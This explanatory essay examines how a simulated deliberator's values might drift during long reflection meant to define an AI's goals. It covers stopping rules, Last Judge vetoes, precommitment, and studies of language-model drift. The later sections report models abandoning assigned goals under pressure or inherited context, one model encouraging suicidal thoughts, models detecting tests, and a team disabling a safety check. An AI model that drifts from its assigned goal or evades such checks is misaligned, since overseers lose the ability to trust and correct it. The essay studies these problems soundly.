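Over time, a steady push in one direction moves a value much further than random changes of the same size. Suppose the importance Ruth gives to insects moves by one point a year on a long scale. If it always rises, it has moved n points after n years. If it is equally likely to rise or fall each year, most of the movements cancel out. The square of the distance then averages n, so the typical distance is the square root of n.

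| Years | Steady drift | Typical random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 100 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 400 points | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 points | 100 points |

With an alarm at 20 points, steady drift reaches the limit in 20 years, while random drift typically needs about 400. Their growth in the table could help tell them apart, since quadrupling the time quadruples steady drift but only doubles random drift.

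A single run is too noisy to show this reliably, so the designers would run many copies. Random drift sends the copies in different directions but leaves their average close to the baseline. With 100 independent copies, the average moves only a tenth as far as a typical copy, or about two points after 400 years. The designers could remove most of the random drift by using that average as the answer, at least for values that make sense as numbers. Averaging would not remove steady drift, because steady drift moves every copy the same way.

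Steady movement away from a baseline has a cause, but that cause could be a good argument. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on idealized values, the author looks back on past changes of mind and sees an attempt to stay open to logical arguments, not someone who "stumbled randomly through the landscape". Many people could say the same, although memory tends to make the past look more orderly than it was. Ruth and her fellow beekeepers also moved steadily, and they would remember having had excellent reasons. The shape of the curve can rule out chance, but someone still has to judge whether a large distance from the baseline is bad.

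### A cap of two or three steps

One commenter suggested a compromise: keep a person's values within two or three steps of their present ones. An AI that never adopted values its owner finds objectionable today would be safe in one sense, but it would also leave a profound racist racist forever, whatever the evidence. A short chain of steps allows some growth, and the commenter hoped it couldn't lead to anything horrifying.

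The three-step cap limits the number of steps but not their size. If each step preserves 97 percent agreement with the one before, three steps leave 91 percent agreement with the start. If each preserves only 70 percent, three steps leave 34 percent, which is less than the 40 percent left after thirty steps at 97 percent. The proposal also doesn't specify what counts as a step. A conversion after one terrible night might count as one step, and so might a small correction to Ruth's views on wasps. A limit on measured distance, such as the alarm at 80 percent, avoids this problem.

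The option to raise the cap later is more dangerous. In Armstrong's chain, three steps lead from the first self to the fourth, who cares about all living things, which is unusual but not horrifying. If the fourth self can then grant himself three more steps, he becomes the seventh, who wants to destroy all life, and the cap will only have paused the drift. To limit the total drift, either the first self has to keep control of the cap, or later selves always have to measure their three steps from the original baseline.

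Even a cap that nobody can raise may do more harm than good if the deliberator starts out badly wrong. Under a cap of three steps, for example, someone who uses all three to undo a few prejudices has none left for anything else.

### Shuffling the arguments

All of these tests assume there is one path to measure. Critics of CEV have objected that people may end up with different values depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or on their mood at the time. If Ruth read about insect nervous systems first, she might then treat the beauty of a hive as a distraction, but if she fell in love with the hive first, she might read the same research as proof of what she already felt. If such accidents decide the outcome, there may be no single conclusion that Ruth would reach after hearing everything.

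The evidence gives little support to the idea that order effects disappear once people know about them. The reasoning is that most people don't want values that depend on the order of the arguments, so they would keep reflecting until their values became stable. But in experiments on moral dilemmas, philosophers with doctorates who claimed expertise in ethics were swayed by the order of the cases at least as much as other people. Robin Hanson told the philosopher Agnes Callard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Evidence order bias* that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and that clever people are often just better at justifying theirs.

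However, critics have disputed how much those experiments show, and a short test differs from a deliberation that lasts years. Ruth could also find out what she would have thought if she had heard the arguments in another order, which no ordinary philosopher can do.

Designers can test whether the order of arguments affects a simulated person's conclusions by starting many copies from the same baseline, giving each the same arguments in a different order, and comparing the results. If nearly all the copies agree, the order made little difference. If 60 out of 100 end up devoted to bees and the other 40 don't care about them, any one copy's devotion is weak evidence of what the person's original values supported.

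Trying every order is impractical, because ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A random sample is enough to find the more common problems. If one order in ten leads to a different conclusion, 20 copies have about an 88 percent chance of including such an order, and 44 copies have about a 99 percent chance. To separate the effect of order from the effect of mood, the designers should also run several copies with the same order and small random differences. If those copies disagree with each other just as much, the order isn't causing the disagreement.

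Some orders of the arguments are unfair, because a reply makes little sense before the objection it answers, and a proof about population ethics may be useless to someone who hasn't learned the terms. The designers would have to keep such pairs in sequence and shuffle the rest. Six arguments have 720 possible orders, but if they form three pairs that must each stay in sequence, only 90 remain. Whoever decides which arguments depend on which gains some influence over the result.

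The designers would also have to choose the sample before they see any conclusions. Otherwise they could keep drawing new samples until the copies reached a conclusion they liked. Yudkowsky worried about a similar temptation for programmers who reject one way of extrapolating humanity's wishes and try another. He would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

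The test can't detect a bad argument that persuades people wherever it comes in the sequence. If every Ruth falls for the argument about bees, all the copies will agree and the result will look reliable. One commenter under Armstrong's post suggested counting a process's different endpoints. If people with very different starting values all end up in a few places, the outcome may depend more on the process than on those values. Another commenter didn't find this suspicious, since there may be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. But human minds did not evolve to hear every possible moral argument, so a shared endpoint could be an accident of how they work. Running the test on people with different starting values would show whether they converge, but not why.

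If the copies do split, Yudkowsky's answer, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), is that the AI should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that cohere. Where there are several endpoints, it should keep acceptable options open without choosing between them. If half the Ruths want to protect every insect and half don't care, the AI could avoid wiping out any species and leave the rest for later. Keeping options open works for choices that can wait. Another response is to pick an endpoint at random, because any of them might be far better than most things an AI could do. That is reasonable if every endpoint is at least decent, but reckless if one of them is the seventh Armstrong.

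Ruth could also show the copies the split and let them argue about it. They might find the step where the order misled them, or they might disagree again about how to resolve the split. The definition would then have to specify how long they may keep trying.

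## Can a rule fixed in advance say when to stop?

Copies of Ruth who disagree could argue for centuries, and a single Ruth could keep finding new arguments for as long. The definition therefore needs a stopping rule, which the designers have to write before they know what Ruth will find.

A rule could stop the process after a fixed amount of subjective time, when the answer hasn't changed for a set period, when separate runs agree, when a drift alarm goes off, or when Ruth says she has finished. Any of these rules can cut Ruth off while she is still learning, or accept her answer when she is permanently deluded.

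| Rule | Stopping too early | Accepting a settled delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 100 years | Ruth would have finished her work on insect pain in year 101 | Ruth starts taking orders from a beetle in year 40 and is still taking them in year 100 |
| Stop after 50 years without a change of answer | Ruth spends 50 years building better instruments and hasn't yet used them | Ruth thinks the beetle has settled the matter, so she never reopens it |
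| Stop when ten runs agree | After a week, all ten agree that insects don't matter, because they believed it on the first day | All ten fall for the same bad argument that bees matter more than people |
| Stop at an alarm and keep the last answer before it | Ruth accepts good evidence that insects feel pain, which sets off the alarm, so her old answer stands | Ruth's delusion grows so slowly that it has shaped her answers long before the alarm goes off |
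| Stop when Ruth says she has finished | Ruth is bored and wants to get out | Ruth announces that the beetle has told her to stop |

A fixed time is the hardest rule to manipulate, because nothing Ruth thinks or does can move the date. It also gives her an end to look forward to, as the Mars-500 crew had. But the designers have to choose the date. Suppose Ruth has a 2 percent chance each year of finding the argument that settles her question, and a separate 0.1 percent chance each year of drifting beyond recovery. The chance that after t years she has found the argument and hasn't drifted is:

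(1 − 0.98ᵗ) × 0.999ᵗ

The chance of a good answer peaks at about 82 percent after roughly 150 years, and after ten thousand years it has fallen to about 1 in 22,000. If the yearly risk of drift is 1 percent instead, the peak comes after about 55 years and is only 39 percent. Designers who had chosen to stop at 150 years would then have a 21 percent chance of a good answer. Nobody knows either rate, so designers cannot calculate the best time to stop.

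Waiting for the answer to settle avoids choosing a date, but it can favour deluded people. Imagine 1,000 Ruths, of whom 100 have settled into a delusion and will never change their answer. The other 900 are sane and still learning, and each has a 2 percent chance of changing her answer in any year. If the rule requires 50 unchanged years, all 100 deluded Ruths qualify at the first opportunity, along with about 328 sane ones, so 23 percent of the accepted answers are deluded. More cautious designers might require 150 unchanged years. Only about 43 sane Ruths would then qualify at the first opportunity, and 70 percent of the accepted answers would be deluded. The longer wait makes the process less likely to cut off a sane Ruth too soon, but it favours the deluded Ruths because they never change their answers.

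Stopping when runs agree has a related weakness. Fresh copies agree most at the beginning, so the designers would have to add a minimum time. An alarm is more useful for cancelling a run than for choosing an answer. In the earlier example, where agreement with the baseline fell to 97 percent of its previous level at every step, the alarm went off at step 8. Keeping the answer from step 7 would mean accepting one from a deliberator who had already changed almost a fifth of her views.

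In the simplest version of QACI, the deliberator declares when to stop, which at least draws on someone's understanding of the problem. A person can often tell when a proof is finished, and a fixed time limit can't take that into account. But Ruth has to judge whether more thought would help with the same mind that may have gone wrong.

### A process that approves of itself

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong describes this weakness in general terms. People who try to make their morality consistent adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until these no longer conflict, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They stop when they no longer want to change anything. Whether they have finished therefore depends only on the morality they have reached, not on the values they started with. Armstrong calls this a self-referential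 convergence criterion, and a horrible morality can meet it as easily as a good one.

Errors during the deliberation make a bad ending more likely. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to preserve human cultures and also to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult. Dropping one completely would remove the difficulty, but the person would then be unlikely to take it up again.

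Suppose Ruth faces this conflict, and each year she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a good way to reconcile the two values and a 1 in 500 chance of giving one of them up (the figures are invented). Either event ends the conflict for good, so two times out of three it ends with her giving up a value. Once she has given one up, more time doesn't help, because she no longer sees anything to fix.

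A commenter pointed out that people can also lose a value that never conflicted with their others. Most Westerners have stopped honouring their ancestors, which was burdensome, and the dead could not object. A reply attributed this to the human habit of avoiding demanding commitments while professing them. But a deliberator with that habit could still end up with a short, consistent list of values that are easy to satisfy.

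Armstrong lists several remedies: reducing the errors, specifying most of the right values beforehand, keeping the process close to its starting point, and learning to recognize and avoid bad endings. Specifying the values beforehand would leave Ruth little to do, and keeping her close to the start requires the same sort of distance limit as drift detection.

One suggestion for recognizing bad endings was that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality simpler. The morality would then develop like a body of law, and nobody could resolve its inconsistencies by discarding half of it. Armstrong liked the idea and recalled having proposed something similar. But another commenter imagined someone with one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for everyone else. Giving up the distinction would make this person's morality simpler and plainly better. A sudden loss of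 complexity is therefore worth investigating, but it's a poor reason to reject an answer automatically.

Designers might also require the final Ruth to approve of the whole procedure that produced her. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* explains how this could backfire, using a possible outcome called Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces him and no other. Dave would pass the test, but someone who had noticed a serious flaw in the procedure would fail it, even though the designers most need to hear from that person.

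Other commenters doubted that values should converge at all. Societies have never reached a final set of values, and one participant thought it more useful to ask how we want values to change. That may be good advice for a society, but an AI waiting for Ruth's conclusions needs something to act on in the meantime.

### If no run qualifies

The designers can combine the rules, for example by requiring ten runs that each last between 50 and 200 years and stay within a set distance of the baseline, and that all reach the same answer. Each added condition excludes some delusions but also makes it more likely that the runs will fail the test. If each run independently had a 90 percent chance of meeting its own conditions, all ten would do so only 35 percent of the time, and their answers would still have to match. The designers therefore have to specify in the definition what happens if the conditions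 aren't met.

Leaving the answer blank could be dangerous. If the AI treats a missing value function as one that gives every outcome the same score, it has no reason to prefer doing nothing to flooding a city. Accepting the run that came closest to passing isn't much better, because the designers had reasons for rejecting it. The safest default is probably an orderly shutdown that the designers specify without relying on anything Ruth has written. Yudkowsky likewise wanted an unworkable CEV to "fail visibly and safely". A deliberator who concluded that no AI should act on her answer could also fail on purpose to trigger the shutdown.

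A visible failure lets the designers try again, but repeated attempts bring back the problem with rollback. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV. The version that finally passed would probably still have flaws, but none that the designers could see.

The designers also have to respect the shutdown. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team whose safeguard keeps stopping the launch. They disable the safeguard because they think it is probably faulty and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. Their decision might be reasonable given what they know, but they could still be launching an AI that the safeguard had correctly stopped.

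### A judge with only an off switch

The Last Judge would be a further check after the stopping rule, seeing CEV's predicted outcome and answering only yes or no. Yudkowsky's principle is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A judge who could edit the outcome would be choosing everyone's future, but one who rejects it leaves humanity no worse off than before the project began.

Yudkowsky defended this limit against a reader who worried that CEV might let a majority take away somebody's rights. He answered that one could add at most a Last Judge with an off switch, because fixing the result in advance would make the exercise a farce. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to build a safe AI. If their judge looked ahead and saw that everyone would end up an atheist, the team would be tempted to meddle, so he would advise them to surround the judge with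 safeguards, and he tries to follow the same advice himself. Even a judge with only a veto faces some of this temptation, since they can keep rejecting outcomes until they get one they like.

Anyone acting as the judge could recognize a world in which everybody is dead, and a veto is valuable if it stops that. Yudkowsky also describes a harder case, in which an AI extends individual freedom to infants and, by following their wishes too literally, turns them into strange super-infants who never become ordinary people. The judge sees weeping parents, reads wise philosophical arguments for what happened to their children, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. The judge can only approve or veto the whole outcome, so they can't reject the part about infants and keep the rest.

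Ruth's answer would also be hard to judge if it is a long mathematical function, because someone would first have to predict what an AI would do with it. The AI itself would probably have to make that prediction, so the judge would be relying on the machine they were supposed to check.

The designers might replace the ordinary judge with an idealized one who can follow the arguments. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a case in which they try to idealize a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. Their judge is intelligent enough to realize that it didn't come from a human. It feels uneasy about interfering in a human project, so it approves a terrible outcome that Steve would have stopped if he had understood it. The story is far-fetched, but a cleverer judge could easily approve an outcome for reasons unrelated to whether it is good. An ordinary person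 seems the better choice, provided the designers expect them to catch only obvious disasters.

### Ulysses and the Russian heir

A stopping rule binds a later version of the person who agreed to it. The Ruth of year 150 may want another century, or insist that her latest answer should count. Philosophers and social scientists call this kind of arrangement precommitment. According to the definition Verbeek (2007) attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster, a person commits herself by acting now to reduce the options she will have later.

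The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. According to Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), people may bind themselves in this way to protect against passion, a change in their preferences, or time-inconsistency, where a plan that seems best today won't seem best when the time comes. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

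Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is fairly easy, because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses what the song does, and its power ends once the ship has passed. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that precommitment is a "cold" decision made to prevent "hot" ones. That view doesn't obviously fit a deliberator, who may be calmer after a century of thought than she was on the first day.

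Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as only his later self.

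In middle age he does ask. Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement. But nothing has clouded the Russian's judgement, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. On that view, his wife can refuse only if the man she promised is, in some sense, a different person from the man who is asking. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way, because the psychological connections that he thinks matter in survival can weaken over the years.

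Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this undermines the original arrangement. If the older man is a different self, the younger man had no right to give away the older one's land, because nobody can bind another person with a promise. The wife has presumably changed too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck even suggests that losing the young man might make her his widow, so the document's condition about a wife's consent would no longer apply to her.

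The property objection is good, but it has less force against a stopping rule. The older Russian would have owned the estate, whereas the later Ruth never owned the AI's goal. The designers wanted her help in finding it. They still have to explain why the rule should favour the first Ruth when the later one is sane and disagrees.

Elster himself came to doubt how often apparent self-binding really is self-binding. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), which opens the book containing his chapter on Ulysses, he recalls a comment by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth about constitutions than his earlier view, and he notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The more a later Ruth differs from the first, the more the stopping rule resembles a constitution that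 one generation writes for another.

### Patients who plan for a relapse

Psychiatry uses a version of the Ulysses arrangement called a self-binding directive. A patient who is well tells doctors to treat them during a future episode of severe illness, even if they refuse at the time.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked whether a person's care plan should stand even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it over the next six weeks. Of these, 77 percent thought the idea was good, 13 percent were ambivalent and 10 percent were against it.

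The researchers then analysed the reasons of the 565 people who had explained their answers clearly enough. Of these, 463 (82 percent) were in favour. That figure is higher partly because ambivalent people were less likely to give a reason. Among the 463 supporters, 411 said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many described a definite shift, after which they could no longer make sound decisions about treatment.

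Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 argued that their thinking during an episode was still valid. One described being happy and productive while manic, and expected psychiatrists to see only destruction. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Opponents also worried about practical problems, such as a plan going out of date. Only twelve people in the whole group were concerned about confirming that a patient had lost the ability to decide before anyone used the directive, although this is a central worry among lawyers and ethicists.

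The response rate was only 5.6 percent, counting carers who filled in a parallel survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The question also began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Many respondents were judging something they hadn't tried. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, found that 88 percent wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 percent hadn't done so.

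More recent studies have looked at directives in other countries. The Netherlands has had a law on them since 2008, and *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with Dutch patients and professionals with experience of legally enforceable ones. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews in Germany with 17 patients, relatives and professionals, and a discussion with five researchers. Interviews on this scale can uncover problems with the directives but can't show how often a directive leads to a better outcome.

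Another recent paper, *Consent in flux*, argues against extending the idea to people who can still make decisions. It considers volunteers who agree to have a brain implant removed at the end of a trial, then change their minds after living with it. It argues that the earlier agreement should not automatically override a competent person's later preference, especially one based on experience. A Ruth who has spent forty years with bees could make the same argument.

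Psychiatric patients usually recover and can then say whether their doctors were right to overrule them. Many respondents in the British survey also knew from experience what they were planning for. They had lived with their diagnosis for an average of 13 years, and 62 percent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health. The first Ruth, by contrast, has never spent a century in a simulation. A drifted Ruth may never return to her old views and look back on the episode, and a Ruth restored from the baseline won't remember it.

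Doctors also have a shared standard of illness, though some patients dispute how they apply it to mania, and the law sets conditions for overruling a patient. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch clinicians can treat someone against an advance refusal if the person's condition creates a risk of serious harm and the case meets the legal criteria for compulsory treatment. No profession has a comparable test for moral views. Ruth could write a fairly clear directive about taking orders from a beetle, because she can describe the symptoms beforehand and most people would recognize them. To write one about caring too much for bees, she would first have to know how much concern is excessive.

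## What happens when language models run for a long time, and do such checks help them?

Researchers can test resets and panels of fresh copies on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. They can't test them on Ruth, because nobody can yet copy a human mind. With a language model, they can start hundreds of copies from the same state, stop them at any point and compare each one with the original. The results might also apply to Ruth, because the AI only has to predict what she would conclude, and it might use something like a language model to do so.

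A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it runs. Only its context changes, meaning the instructions, messages and earlier output it processes before writing the next word. Clearing the context returns the model to its starting state, much as restoring a checkpoint would return Ruth to hers. Any drift during a run therefore has to come from the text in the context.

### Two copies left to talk

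The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model. The copies had almost no instructions except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times in each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

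Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm and the effect compounds. Ruth's fellow beekeepers did much the same when they praised one another's hives.

Giving Claude a specific task or role made the drift rarer but didn't prevent it. In automated tests that did this, about 13 percent of conversations reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

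When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material appeared. This is a reason to let a deliberator say when she has finished. But these copies had no question to answer, and if Ruth stopped that early, she would have done hardly any work.

Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked for its interpretation. This was close to a review by a fresh copy, since the reviewer hadn't taken part in the conversations. It expressed surprise at the content but approved of it, and concluded that such conversations should continue. Anthropic hadn't asked it to look for faults, so it could easily have missed them. Still, a reviewer with the same tastes as the older copy may see nothing wrong with where those tastes led.

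Later Claude models end up on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of newer tests with 200 conversations per model, lists the most common topic for each. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 percent), and uncertainty for the more recent Claude Mythos Preview (50 percent). *Section 7*, from the same set of notes, adds that 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, which are harder to recognize as a breakdown than 2,725 spirals.

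Ko and Geiping studied such endpoints more systematically. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, and subtracted the topic's average. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did conversations in which neither side had a position to defend.

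The repeated runs are better evidence that the models end up in separate places than one of the statistics they report. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and read a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But this ratio can never fall below 1, and two models whose endpoints overlapped completely would score about 2. The models scored between 1.5 and 4.1.

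If people have endpoints like these, agreement among ten runs of Ruth may show only where Ruth tends to end up. But the endpoints seem to reflect style more than opinion. Copies without assigned positions settled at their model's typical level of support and didn't push each other towards ever more extreme views.

Pairing different models only partly reduced the problem, and it created another because some models moved much further towards their partners than others did. Across 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano went about 67 percent of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku only 27 percent. A mixed panel of reviewers might similarly take on the habits of the member that changes least, so it would be safer to collect their verdicts before they confer.

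### Agents that lose hold of a goal

Two copies of a model chatting freely have no goal to drift from. In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave each model a simulated investment fund to manage and assigned it one of two conflicting goals, maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. The model then received news articles and stakeholder emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

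The drift score measured how far a model's investments under pressure departed from its own baseline. A model that put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure had a drift of 0.2. The four models tested, all now old, drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximize profits, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when given one to minimize emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced the drift considerably.

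In a harder test, the model first pursued a temporary goal, such as raising the fund's value to a set level, and then had to return to its main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 steps, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The models were generally worse at undoing earlier choices than at making new ones, and would buy the right stocks but fail to sell the wrong ones.

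Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of a run or its content caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single fragment of text, and most of the drift scores fell sharply. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies. The models seem to have continued whatever pattern of behaviour was in the context, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. People also form habits, and if habit matters more than time, a reset schedule based only on the calendar would wrongly treat a year of varied reading and a year at the hives as equally risky.

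In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure. They then gave these models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Model versions that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

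This is the most direct evidence here about handed-on notes. The new model starts out sound and has the original instruction in its context, yet it goes wrong because of what an earlier model left behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the test presented the earlier actions as the model's own. A fresh Ruth would know she was reading another copy's notes, which might make her more critical of them. The effect also varied with the setting, and was different in a simulated emergency room.

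A model's own earlier actions could have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched to the new goal.

The two studies differ on whether asking a model about its goal helps. In the older one, models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal. In the newer one, many models identified the right goal and still didn't follow it properly. An alarm that relied on Ruth's stated values could miss that kind of failure.

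### Measuring distance from inside

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a model's internal activity instead of its choices to measure drift. They recorded the activity of three openly available models while the models played 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan, and while they behaved normally. The assistant axis is the direction from the average activity for the characters to the average normal activity. A model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant.

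The researchers then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The pattern fits Armstrong's view that working on theorems is safer than thinking about morality, and it gives some reason to worry about a deliberator whose job is philosophy.

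The latest message had the most influence on where the next reply fell on the axis, with its content explaining 53 to 77 percent of the variation. It explained only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Each message also depended on the earlier conversation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely. Still, the movement along the axis looks more like a reaction to the situation than damage that builds up over the years.

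Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement. Let h be the model's internal activity at a given moment, v the direction of the axis and τ the lowest position allowed. The correction is:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose the limit is 5. A model at position 6 stays as it is, while a model at position 3 is pushed 2 back towards the assistant. The researchers tested this method on two of the models with prompts that asked them to play harmful characters. The method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

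This kind of measurement doesn't rely on what the model says about itself, but it measures only distance from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives harmful answers more often. A limit on distance would therefore pull Ruth back as firmly if she had become kinder as if she had become cruel. The four ability tests didn't cover changing one's mind for a good reason, so they don't show whether the limit would interfere with that.

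Such an axis would also be hard to build for a person. The researchers set the limit using 912,000 recorded replies from the models in and out of character, but nobody can record Ruth's brain while she sincerely takes on the character of a demon.

### Summaries and reminders

Long coding sessions with an AI assistant often outgrow the model's context window, so the software replaces earlier material with a summary. These summaries are probably the closest thing in everyday use to handed-on notes. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from real work, mostly programming, to see how the assistant's manner changed and whether the summaries made a difference.

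The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded it, so the original session continued undisturbed. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might choose Python after a long session. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after an equal amount of meaningless filler. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the usual assistant manner. When 23 models received the same long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did with filler.

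The designers could test Ruth in the same way, since a discarded copy can't remember the test or warn later copies. She might still notice that she was being tested. In an experiment described in *Section 7*, models had to tell real transcripts from transcripts in which they had written the user's messages. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing.

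The drift in Ding and colleagues' study usually appeared early and didn't grow steadily. Summaries made almost no difference to it. Across 169 summaries, the average change from before to after was 0.03 points, within the margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. Text from unrelated sessions changed the replies about as much, so the models may simply have been reacting to the presence of real work, and the results don't show that the summaries passed on a corrupted point of view.

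A reminder made up of two short messages, each with a scripted reply, had a much larger effect and brought nearly every model close to the top of the scale. But the reminder stated that the assistant has no aesthetic preferences, so it supplied the expected answer to some of the questions. On a separate set of formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no description of the assistant's character helped just as much. If Ruth read a note every morning saying that she doesn't care about insects, she might pass a test of her old values without holding them.

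The result also depended on who did the grading. Graders from five model families disagreed about whether the average change was away from the usual manner or towards it. They agreed more when comparing models, and all of them found more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A drift alarm for Ruth would have the same weakness if it used a single grader. Some newer models still drift. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Fable 5.1 in between.

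### A second look from a fresh session

Language model users can get a rough version of review by a fresh copy by asking a new session to check work from an old one. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors. The new session received only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it. Song found that it reviewed the work better than the original session did, and suggested that the earlier conversation biases a model towards defending its own output.

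*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the data and found no clear advantage for fresh sessions. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. Fresh sessions scored 28.6 percent and original sessions 27.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores this low mean that reviewers in both kinds of session missed most of the errors, raised mostly false alarms, or both.

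In another experiment by Song, a second round of review lowered performance and increased false alarms by 62 percent. Song attributes this to the model becoming more confident in its existing mistakes instead of gaining a new perspective. If Ruth is like this, asking five copies to review a conclusion five times each won't give the designers 25 independent opinions.

The F1 score doesn't show whether two reviewers miss the same errors, which matters most for a vote. Ko and Geiping cite a proof that debating models of similar ability converge on the majority's opinion. They also cite simulations in which copies of one model moved towards agreement, and logical fallacies measurably contributed to this. If most of the Ruths miss the same error, a discussion could therefore silence the one who noticed it.

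Models may also overrate their own work. *Cross-Context Review* cites earlier research in which models rated their own output above that of others, and Menon and colleagues cite work suggesting that more advanced models may be able to recognize their own output and favour it. A new session removes the conversation in which the model wrote something, but not the tendencies that made it write that way. A fresh Ruth might similarly find her older self's essay on bees convincing because it is the kind of essay she would write.

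### If a language model stands in for Ruth

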